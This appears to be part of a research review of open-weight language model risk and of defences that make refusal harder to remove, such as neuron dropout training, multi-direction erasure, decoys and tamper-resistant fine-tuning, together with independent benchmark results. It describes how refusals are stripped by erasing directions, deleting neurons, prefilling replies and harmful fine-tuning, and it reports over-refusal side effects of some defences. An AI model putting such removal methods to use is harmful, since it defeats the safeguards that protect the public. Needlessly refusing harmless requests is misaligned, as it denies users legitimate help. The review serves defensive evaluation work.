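How much danger an open release adds depends partly on what else is available. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing each open model's release date with those of closed models that performed about as well. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025.

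The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills. The higher one comes from simulated networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it ran fewer of these tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results do not show how either kind of model would perform against a well-protected company.

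GLM-5.3 does not clearly continue the trend. CAISI put it about four months behind, while Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at six to seven months. The estimates come from different tests, so we cannot tell from them whether the gap has narrowed further since GLM-5.2.

The gap matters to AISI because it gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have an ability, their developers can monitor its use, ban customers and withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model has it, anyone can use it without refusals, and nobody can reverse that. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which found in 2025 that an update had made one of its closed models excessively flattering and went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because the copies were on other people's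 machines.

Supporters of open releases reply that the predicted harm has been slow to appear. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out.

The observation carries some weight, particularly against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to discover it and trace the model involved. They may never trace the model, since a privately run model leaves no records with a provider. Axios reported in August that researchers had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, so attackers were at least trying such tools. The report does not show whether anyone had removed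 a model's refusals, or whether the attack would have failed without AI.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a less visible kind of harm. Saxe argues that no single difficult task holds back most cybercrime, but that a private AI system that helps with many tasks could change the whole business. One operator might manage a team of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them. If so, there would be more attacks of familiar kinds, and they would be hard to attribute to any one model's release.

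A Lawfare commentary draws a different conclusion from the same spread of abilities. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should focus on strengthening the security of their own and private systems. Better defences are worthwhile whatever happens to open models, but the argument is much stronger for cyberattacks, where a software update can fix a vulnerability, than for biology, which has no equivalent fix. The commentary also treats delay as worthless, although even a few months would let defenders repair many of the flaws a new model can find.

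Open weights have benefits unrelated to refusals. AISI notes that organisations can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. It can also be cheaper, with AISI estimating that one long test run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights, and nearly all the experiments on locating refusals would have been impossible without them.

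Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change regards preventing a concentration of power as the clearest reason for open models, according to newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The article presents the wider dispute as one between Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Both have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones and has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

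### Legitimate uses of models that do not refuse

The benefits of open weights do not automatically extend to versions without refusals, but some people have good reasons to want such a version. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its investigation because safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping. An investigator has to read malicious code and work out what it did, and requests for help with this can look much like an attacker's.

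The example shows less than it may seem to. Axios calls the model GLM-5.2 and does not say that its refusals had been removed. The investigators needed a model that would help with defensive work, and a model can do that while still refusing to help with weapons or fraud.

Researchers who measure dangerous abilities need models that rarely refuse, because refusals hide those abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit partly for this purpose, and Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for a similar reason. These researchers can make such models themselves and don't need to publish them.

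In the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. In the same report, Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, and points out that whoever releases such a model loses control of it. Weidmann may be right about most users, but there are no usage figures to check this. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks also depends on how much damage the other users could do, which grows as the models become more capable.

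Andrew Arditi, whose team identified the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". Arditi would like researchers to look for something between a model its developer fully controls and one with almost no restrictions, so that users could adapt a model without removing every safeguard. The developer of a closed model can do this by giving approved security teams wider access. It is much harder with open weights, because someone who can loosen one restriction can usually loosen the others.

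### Tampering tests and legal requirements

Before releasing a model, a developer could remove its refusals and repeat its safety tests to see how it then behaves. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the real risks of an open-weight model, and they list designing good ones among the field's unsolved technical problems.

Developers vary in how much they report about their models' safeguards. CAISI found that Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards against prompts or tampering. By contrast, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it in 2025, and published what it found.

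According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so it is more useful to report how much effort the removal took and what the model could do afterwards than only whether the model passed or failed. Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3 come close to this, since they give the cost of the edit, the refusals that remained and the effect on the model's answers to science questions. They do not include a test of hazardous biology after the edit, which would be needed to estimate the safety gap.

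The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial tests. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to this group. But it does not specifically require tests on a version of the model without refusals, so a developer might test only with prompts and obtain the kind of lower bound that CAISI reported. In the United States, Axios wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models.

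Government testing has so far come too late to affect these releases. CAISI published each of its two assessments about three weeks after the weights became public, by which time people could already download and edit the models.

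## Training that spreads refusal across the model

A developer who tests a model with its refusals removed learns how dangerous it could become, but this does not make the refusals harder to remove. Several research groups have tried to make removal harder during training, using the same attribution methods that exposed the weakness. Some find the parts of the model that carry refusal and train the model to refuse without them. Others try to stop an attacker from finding the refusal direction.

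### Training with neurons switched off

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for developers who fine-tune a model before releasing it. The defence assumes that refusals are fragile because they depend on a small set of neurons, and it repeats a cycle meant to enlarge that set.

The researchers first run harmful and harmless requests through the model and fit a simple classifier to the activations in each layer. They select the neurons that are the strongest signs of harm according to the classifier. These neurons predict harmfulness, but the model may not use them to refuse.

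Next, they set the outputs of those neurons to zero and train the model to refuse anyway. The part of the loss that concerns safety has three terms:

safety loss = refusal loss + refusal loss with the neurons off + difference between the model's outputs with the neurons on and off

The second term pushes refusal into other neurons. Suppose that a model refuses when a signal is strong enough, and that two neurons contribute to it:

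refusal signal = *a* × *h*₁ + *b* × *h*₂

Both neurons output 1 for a harmful request, and the weights are *a* = 3 and *b* = 0. The signal is 3, all of it from the first neuron. If the researchers set *h*₁ to 0, the signal disappears and the loss rises. Changing *a* can't help because it is now multiplied by 0, so the slope of the loss with respect to *a* is 0. The same is true of the weights that feed into the first neuron. Training can therefore lower this loss only by changing something else, such as *b*. If *b* rises to 3, the full signal is 6, and deleting either neuron still leaves 3.

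The researchers refit the classifiers at intervals so that they can also select and switch off neurons that have newly learned to carry the signal. This spreads refusal further across the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, when they refit the classifiers a quarter as often, the success rate of an attack that deletes safety neurons rose from 4% to 26%.

The model learns an ordinary task at the same time, and the safety and task gradients often conflict. When they do, the method picks one at random and subtracts from it the part that opposes the other. The same arithmetic is used to erase a direction from an activation.

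Gao and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B, and used a separate safety model to judge the answers. After fine-tuning for sentiment classification, deleting safety neurons succeeded 81–89% of the time on undefended models and 2–4% of the time on defended ones. The success rates of five kinds of adversarial prompt fell from 15–41% to at most 1%. The defence lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points on the sentiment task and by 2 to 7 points when the task was school mathematics. The study did not measure needless refusals, so some of the improvement could come from models that refuse too much.

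The results also do not fit the simple explanation very well. The deletion attack succeeded 71% of the time after ordinary refusal training with no neurons switched off. It succeeded 78% of the time when training kept the neurons switched off but dropped the third term of the loss, and 80% when training left out the correction for conflicting gradients. Only the full combination worked, and it is not obvious why removing one component should undo nearly all the protection.

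Gao and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to the defence. One attack repeated the defence's own search on the finished model, deleting the neurons it found and searching again, for five rounds. It succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 83% on the undefended model. Another searched with nonlinear classifiers and succeeded 5% of the time. These tests are relevant because they target the claim that refusal has spread. However, the researchers report the same task accuracy as for the intact model, which suggests that they did not measure it again after the deletions. If five rounds of deletion left a model producing nonsense, the judge would have counted that output as safe.

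The paper also proves that the method lowers an upper bound on attack success, but the proof assumes that the selected neurons stay off and are therefore out of the attacker's reach. They are on again in the released model, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

*SafeNeuron* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes a milder approach. It identifies safety neurons once, then freezes them while training the model on preferred and rejected answers, so that other parts have to learn instead. This probably creates less pressure to build a backup. In the example above, freezing *a* at 3 keeps the signal at 3, so the model already refuses and there is little pressure to raise *b*. When Gao and colleagues tested SafeNeuron, attacks that deleted safety neurons still succeeded 21–28% of the time. That is much better than no defence, though Gao's team has a competing method.

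### Erasing one direction after another

ReFAT, short for refusal feature adversarial training, applies a similar idea to directions. Adversarial training usually means searching for inputs that defeat a model and then training the model to withstand them, which takes a lot of computing. ReFAT replaces the search with a simulated loss of the refusal direction. During training on harmful requests, it erases the direction from the activations and trains the model to refuse regardless:

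loss = −log *p*(refusal | harmful request, refusal direction erased)

Training that spreads refusal across the model could help against jailbreak prompts as well as edits to the model, because many jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that all six jailbreaks they examined suppressed it, by up to 83%.

They object that ReFAT protects against the loss of only one direction. They borrow a distinction from engineering, where a lock that opens when the power fails is fail-open and one that stays shut is fail-closed. They consider current models fail-open, because losing one direction is enough to make the models comply, even though refusal involves several.

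Their own method runs for ten rounds. In each round, they use the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, and add it to a list. They then erase every direction on the list at once and train the model to refuse without them. On harmless requests, they erase nothing and train the model to stay close to the original. After the last round, they keep the version that performed best on a separate set of attacks.

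The table gives the attack success rate when they erased a refusal direction, found either by subtracting averages or by optimisation.

| Model | Difference in means, undefended → defended | Optimised direction, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% → 1.5% | 63.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% → 0% | 93.0% → 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% → 0% | 93.0% → 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% → 0% | 44.0% → 0% |

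On Llama 3 8B, erasing all ten directions found in training raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. The same test raised it to 97% in a variant trained with only the latest direction erased in each round. The variant evidently still relied on earlier directions, so it matters that each training round erases all the directions found so far.

But a single newly optimised direction did better than those ten together, at 17%. The redundancy therefore protects the model well when an attacker erases directions the defender thought of, but less well when the attacker erases new ones. Coalson and Hong also erased only one new direction at a time, whereas an attacker could look for several. This kind of search may no longer be able to find some of the refusal, since the last five directions were hardly active on any request. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model had begun to encode refusal nonlinearly.

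Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the method lowered the average success rate of the six jailbreaks from 28% to 1.6%. Average accuracy on six general tests fell by half a point. Each training step took about twice as much computation as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Needless refusals were a larger drawback. Coalson and Hong tested the models on 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The share answered fell from 100% to 76% for Gemma 2 9B and from 72% to 46% for Llama 2 7B. It fell by only 6 points for Llama 3 8B and rose slightly for Qwen2.5 14B. These figures may understate the problem, because the training data included 200 other prompts from the same set.

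One of the defence's weakest results was against an attack that needs no attribution. Anyone running a model can write the first words of its answer, such as "Sure, here is", and let it continue. The defence lowered the attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate stayed above 83% for Llama 3 8B, even though that model had resisted the erasure of all ten directions.

### Making the removal costly

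Training could protect refusal without making it impossible to remove, if removing it also damaged the model's other abilities. This should happen when refusal depends on many of the parts that also do ordinary work. An attacker who excludes the weights needed for ordinary tasks from deletion, as Wei and colleagues did, would then have few left to delete, and one who deletes those too would be left with a worse model.

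Coalson and Hong tested this by repeating the procedure of Wei and colleagues on four defended models and their originals. They varied how many weights counted as important for safety and for utility, and recorded the highest accuracy remaining at each attack success rate. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% with an accuracy loss of less than 8%. The defended versions lost about 19% before any passed 85%. Llama 3 8B was the most resistant. Its original version reached 88% after a loss of 13%, while the defended version reached only 78% after a loss of nearly 25%.

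This is direct evidence for the intended trade-off, and it is more convincing because the defended models had been trained to withstand erased directions but not deleted weights. However, the researchers scored answers by their opening phrases, so incoherent text could count as compliance. That would overstate the attack's success on heavily damaged models, and the defended models may be more robust than they appear.

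Tying refusal to general ability also makes it harder for developers to correct a model that refuses too much, since any later change to its refusals may affect its other skills. This is a drawback for anyone who fine-tunes the model for honest purposes.

### Making the direction hard to estimate

An attacker who erases a direction has to estimate it first, normally as a difference in means. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to make this estimate uninformative. The researchers, who work at JPMorgan Chase, measure how well the two kinds of request separate along the estimated direction:

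separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

If harmful requests average 3 along the direction, harmless ones average 1, and each group has a variance of 0.5, the separability is 4. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9 and the variances stay the same, the separability falls to 0.04. A request's position along the direction is then a poor indicator of whether it is harmful. Dividing by the variance prevents the model from lowering the separability just by shrinking all its activations.

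At each step of training, an algorithm picks the harmful and harmless requests that are still easiest to tell apart, and the model learns to make them overlap. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and helpful answers, and train the new model to refuse even after its response has opened with words such as "Sure, here is".

A model can still refuse harmful requests when the harmful and harmless groups have the same average, because the groups can differ in other ways. For example, if half the harmful requests lie at 0 on some axis and half at 4, while the harmless ones all lie at 2, both groups average 2, but a later layer can distinguish them by their distance from 2. Brugere and colleagues infer that refusal must depend on some structure of this general kind, which erasing the estimated direction does not remove, but they do not identify it.

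Researchers tested the defence on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, against four ways of editing the weights and against prewritten openings. A trained classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. On Qwen2.5 7B, erasing the difference in means gave a score of 0.80 without the defence and 0.05 with it. An automated tool that searches for the most effective edit gave scores of 0.85 without the defence and 0.17 with it. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions did not fall, and needless refusals rose only from about 5% to 6%.

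The researchers also checked whether answers were coherent and to the point, and combined these checks with harm, needless refusals and MMLU accuracy in a single score. This is better than measuring harm alone, because one rival defence almost eliminated harm on a small Llama model by refusing 86% of harmless requests. Averaged over the eight models, the combined score was 0.80 for INSEP, 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models.

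The setup of the comparison favours INSEP in two ways. None of the rival defences had been trained against prewritten openings, one of the five attacks. The attacker's sample requests also came largely from the collections used to train INSEP, although Brugere and colleagues report that INSEP still worked when the attacker used an unrelated collection.

The attackers in this study could estimate the direction again on the defended model and choose where and how strongly to apply the edit. They could not use the method of Wollschläger and colleagues, who optimised a new direction for its effect on behaviour. This omission matters more for INSEP than for most defences, because that method does not depend on the difference between averages that INSEP removes. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such an attack, and describe INSEP as making attacks harder.

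### Decoys and aliases

A defender can also spoil the attacker's estimate by planting a false direction. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) rewrite a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model so that harmful requests make them add a large signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. This decoy dominates the difference between the averages, so erasing that difference should remove mostly the decoy and leave the real refusal signal in place.

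The method doesn't require retraining the model itself, and one run takes about two minutes on a single chip. It lowered the success rate of the standard erasure on Llama 3 8B from 85% to 1.8%, and the rate was below 10% in all six model families tested. The success rate of an automated tool that edits the weights fell from 88.7% to 18%.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the decoy. This attacker erases the first direction, estimates another with that one gone, and repeats the process, each time erasing every direction found so far. In the worst case, attack success on Llama 3 8B rose to 65%. The best training-based defence did only slightly better under the same attack, at 58%. A result of 1.8% against a fixed attack is therefore very weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker who repeats the procedure. The decoy forces the attacker to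 do more work, but most of it is computation.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the refusal signal instead of adding a false one. The method changes the matrices that write this signal into the residual stream so that they write a small random vector, the alias, in its place. It then adjusts the later matrices that read from the stream to respond to the alias as they did to the original signal. In principle, the model behaves as before, but an attacker sees only noise where the refusal direction used to be.

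The results were mixed. Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when refusal is stronger. After erasure, Llama 3 8B scored 5.7 without the defence and 7.8 with it, compared with 10.0 for the intact model. For Gemma 2 9B, the defence raised the score after erasure from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the intact model's 7.1. It also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 34%, while Llama's fell by only 1.4 points. The paper gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered, but apparently before the attack, so it is hard to tell how many more requests the defended models would refuse after it. Brugere and colleagues found that the method often left Qwen2.5 7B incoherent or evasive.

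Both disguises work only if the attacker never gets the undisguised model. Truong states that anyone who has the original weights can edit those instead, and Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks them. The unprotected versions of Llama and Gemma have been public for years, so the experiments on those models are only demonstrations. A developer would have to apply either disguise before the first release. A hosting platform could not use it to protect a model that people had already downloaded.

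### Finding edited models and repairing weak ones

Attribution can also help people check a model that someone else has modified. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a test that begins by measuring how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie in a model's activations. A small gap suggests that someone has tampered with the safety training.

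One edited model passed this first check even though it complied 97% of the time. The edit had turned the separating direction slightly, enough to stop refusals, without bringing the two groups closer together. The new direction still had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the original, compared with 0.45 in another edited model. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that a model can still represent harmfulness after it has stopped refusing. A check on the representation alone will therefore miss some edits, including this one, which a simple behavioural test would have caught.

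INSEP could make such checks harder, because it is designed to shrink the gap they measure. It might also weaken filters that detect harmful requests from a model's activations, like the one Zhao and colleagues built. A developer who wants to use both kinds of defence would need to test them together, which nobody seems to have done.

Attribution can also guide repairs. In *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, Shi, Jin and colleagues trace adversarial behaviour in open-ended answers to particular neurons, then tune those neurons to fix the weakness. Repair requires less of attribution than guarding refusal does, because a repair needs only one effective place to intervene.

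### What happens under fine-tuning

All these defences are designed against an attacker who removes neurons, weights or directions. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples doesn't need to locate anything. In the two-neuron example, spreading the signal raised *b* from 0 to 3, so deleting one neuron was no longer enough. But training the model to comply gives a gradient for both *a* and *b*, so it can lower them together. The gradient reaches every part of the model that contributes to refusal, however widely the defender has spread it.

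Brugere and colleagues ran this test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The table gives the harm scores for INSEP and the undefended model after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, and after the most effective direction-based edit.

| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | After the most effective edit |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |

INSEP gave strong protection against editing but almost none against fine-tuning. The six other defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Two did very slightly better than INSEP, and four left the model slightly more harmful than with no defence. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main evaluation because it did not distinguish between defences. That is reasonable for ranking defences against editing, but the failure of all seven matters more than the ranking to a developer deciding whether to release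 a model.

The test covered one very small model and did not include NeuronGuard, Fail-Closed Alignment or the decoy method. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Coalson and Hong report testing against harmful fine-tuning, and Muhamed and colleagues exclude it from the attacks they consider. One of these methods might still hold up better, but the way they work gives little reason to expect it.

Muhamed and colleagues justify the exclusion by arguing that most people who remove refusals use ready-made editing tools rather than training models. If so, a defence against those tools could still reduce casual misuse, but only until someone fine-tuned the defended model and shared the result.

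## Independent tests of tamper-resistant training

Defences that protect refusals against deletion and editing may still fail against fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is the broader aim of keeping a safeguard working however someone changes the model, whether by fine-tuning, pruning, direct editing or a method nobody has tried yet.

No developer can test for all of that. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, recommend narrower claims, like the ratings that certifiers give to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. Most claims about tamper resistance similarly cover only fine-tuning, often without much emphasis on that limit.

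### TAR and the first outside tests

In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a defence called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and rehearses attacks on it during training. At each step, the method fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that a similar attack would do less damage:

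total loss = *a* × safety loss of the attacked copy + *b* × loss of ordinary ability in the original

The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. The hard part is working out how a change to the original would affect the copy after dozens of steps of fine-tuning, which would take a great deal of computing. TAR uses a shortcut and treats the attack as a fixed shift:

attacked weights = original weights + shift

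If the shift stays the same, any change to the original moves the copy by the same amount. The slope of the loss at the copy can then guide the changes to the original.

The choice of safety loss also mattered. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, the model learned to resist only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. For hazardous knowledge, training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, and the resistance lasted throughout the simulated attack.

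An undefended Llama 3 8B model correctly answered 70.5% of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. With TAR, it correctly answered 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 26 kinds of fine-tuning raised this to only 35.2% on average. With four other methods, accuracy returned to between 61% and 66% after fine-tuning.

The results for refusals were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also reduced general ability. In the knowledge experiments, accuracy on unrelated exam questions fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

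In a study first released in December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the tests of TAR's knowledge safeguard and of an earlier defence called RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. In the simplest test of RepNoise, they used the original team's model, code and data and changed only the order of the training examples in each of five runs. At two of the training speeds they tried, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. TAR also failed when they repeated three of the original attacks on it with different random seeds. Other small changes, such as a different training program or prompt format, could also make the defences much less effective.

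*Representation Noising* (2024) acknowledges part of this problem in an appendix. It says that RepNoise's results depended heavily on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run, and gives this as the reason for leaving averages over several seeds out of the main paper.

Even an average across runs would overstate the strength of such a defence, because an attacker who breaks it in one run out of five can keep the model from that run.

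Neither defence was meant to withstand pruning. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested both only against the kinds of attack their developers had chosen, and both failed. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version claims hundreds.

Casper and colleagues found the same gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues know of no outside test that has confirmed resistance beyond several hundred steps. These units differ, because one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks for claims that count examples. The difference in units does not explain the gap for TAR's original claim, which counted steps.

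### What TamperBench tested

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so that researchers could test models and defences in the same way. It covers nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune a model on harmful data; one of these uses data in French, and three add a jailbreak to the data. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text from books, to imitate an accidental loss of refusals. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimises some of the vectors that the model receives as input.

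The researchers applied all nine attacks to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and fine-tuning method, an automated search tried 40 combinations of training settings, for a total of 6,720 runs. The attack on the input vectors took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning attack, so they used one set of published settings for it instead of searching.

The search matters because a defence can hold under one set of conditions and fail under a nearly identical one, as the reruns of TAR and RepNoise showed. If a tenth of all settings defeat a defence, a tester who tries one setting at random has a 90% chance of concluding that the defence works. With 40 random tries, the chance of missing every setting that defeats the defence is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The search in TamperBench also uses earlier results to choose later settings, so it should do better than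 random guessing.

From the 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful model that had lost no more than 10% of its original score on the exam-style test MMLU-Pro. Without this cap, the search favours models that comply with every request but retain little knowledge. Searching over many trials guards against overestimating the defence, while the cap guards against overestimating how useful the attack is.

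Choosing the best of 40 results adds some upward bias, because part of the best score may be luck. The cap is also slightly imprecise, because the researchers measured ability on 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, and the cap allows a fall of 4.5 points. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the main result.

For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the StrongREJECT harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while staying within the cap. Worst-case scores for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90.

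A score of 0.85 does not mean that a model complied 85% of the time. After malicious tampering, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused about 10% of requests, and its answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for being specific and 4.75 for being convincing. Using the averages in the StrongREJECT formula gives

0.9 × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2) / 8 ≈ 0.85

Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the remaining refusals.

Small models instead score lower because they write worse answers. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter version, even though the two refused about equally often.

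Preliminary tests on two larger models gave no sign that size protects them. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after fine-tuning with 64 harmful examples, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86.

### How the defended models did

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had already defended. One used TAR, and another used ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction. A third used representation rerouting, also called circuit breakers, which pushes the model's internal states for harmful requests away from their original values. The fourth used CRL, which extends this idea. The fifth used latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations.

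Four of the five defences made almost no difference under malicious tampering. Models defended with ReFAT, representation rerouting, CRL and LAT had refusal rates of roughly 9–13%, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Worst-case harmfulness was 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without any defence. CRL helped somewhat against harmless fine-tuning, where the average score was 0.26 instead of 0.35.

TAR did better. The model still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, and its worst-case score was 0.76. On a second, automated version of the StrongREJECT scorer, its average under malicious tampering was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score was only 18% before tampering, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Part of this gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the score rose to 24% when another language model graded the answers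 regardless of format.

The 10% cap does not capture this loss, because it compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering. A TAR model could start at 18%, fall to 16.2% and stay within the limit. An attacker would then have a much less capable model than they would get by attacking the undefended version. This gives some protection, but honest users also get a less capable model.

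Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using mostly default settings. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9% without preventing harmful answers. Four others left average harmfulness under malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of these, RSN-Tune, uses attribution. It finds neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests, leaves out those that matter for ordinary tasks, and trains the rest on refusals. Its designers meant it to preserve safety during harmless fine-tuning, but Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that it did so, even with the designers' code.

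Some defences worked against a weaker attack that used less training and only 2% harmful data. A version of the Booster defence tuned for this attack lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a tuned version of TAR lowered the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against full-strength fine-tuning, models trained with any version of either defence still scored at least 0.82. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be useful when a customer's data contains a few bad examples, even if it does little to stop someone trying to remove the refusals.

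### Attacks outside the benchmark

None of TamperBench's nine kinds of tampering involves locating parts of a model and removing them. The paper's background section mentions erasing refusal directions, but its experiments include neither that nor pruning. The worst-case scores are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker who can also remove parts can do at least as well and possibly better.

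The omission makes little difference to the verdict on current models, which all failed anyway, but it matters more for judging particular defences. ReFAT, for example, simulates the loss of the refusal direction during training. TamperBench shows that ReFAT fails against fine-tuning, but not whether it works against an attack that removes that direction. A model trained with a future defence could also pass all nine tests and still stop refusing when someone deletes a few weights.

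In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attack success against two defences against fine-tuning from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, without any fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that harmful responses increased substantially in three other open-weight models after changes to prompts or internal representations, and recommends testing prompts, representations and weights before a release.

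Casper and colleagues' survey of the field found that researchers had not yet tested tamper-resistant training against pruning or low-rank edits. Some newer defences, such as NeuronGuard and Fail-Closed Alignment, have been tested this way, but only by the teams that designed them. *TamperTest*, a second testing framework, covers only fine-tuning, but it measures a model throughout the process instead of only before and after, so it can distinguish a safeguard that fails at once from one that wears away slowly.

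### A theoretical limit on slowing down training

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that one large class of methods cannot stop a capable attacker. The failures so far may therefore not just mean that nobody has found the right method. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.

The class consists of defences that work by making harmful fine-tuning slow. How fast training can go depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Take a loss with two weights:

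loss = ½ (10,000*a*² + *b*²)

Each step of training changes a weight by the step size times the slope. The slope for *a* is 10,000*a*, so any step size above 0.0002 makes *a* overshoot by more each time, and training breaks down. This high curvature in *a* slows learning in *b*, because at a safe step size of 0.0001, *b* shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. If the 10,000 were a 1, a step size of 1 would bring both weights to zero in a single step.

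A defender can create high curvature while keeping the model's answers practically the same. The researchers' method, SpecDef, multiplies part of a weight matrix by a large number and adds a layer that cancels the change. The model's scores on ordinary tests moved by about a point at most. But with a large enough multiplier, fine-tuning ruined the model before it could learn the harmful task, even with training methods that adapt to curvature.

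Ten earlier defences failed the same kind of test when the researchers varied the speed of training. At the fastest speed, a model defended with TAR relearned hazardous biology in about 66 steps on average, compared with 10 for an undefended model. The defended model's average is well below even the several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues reported.

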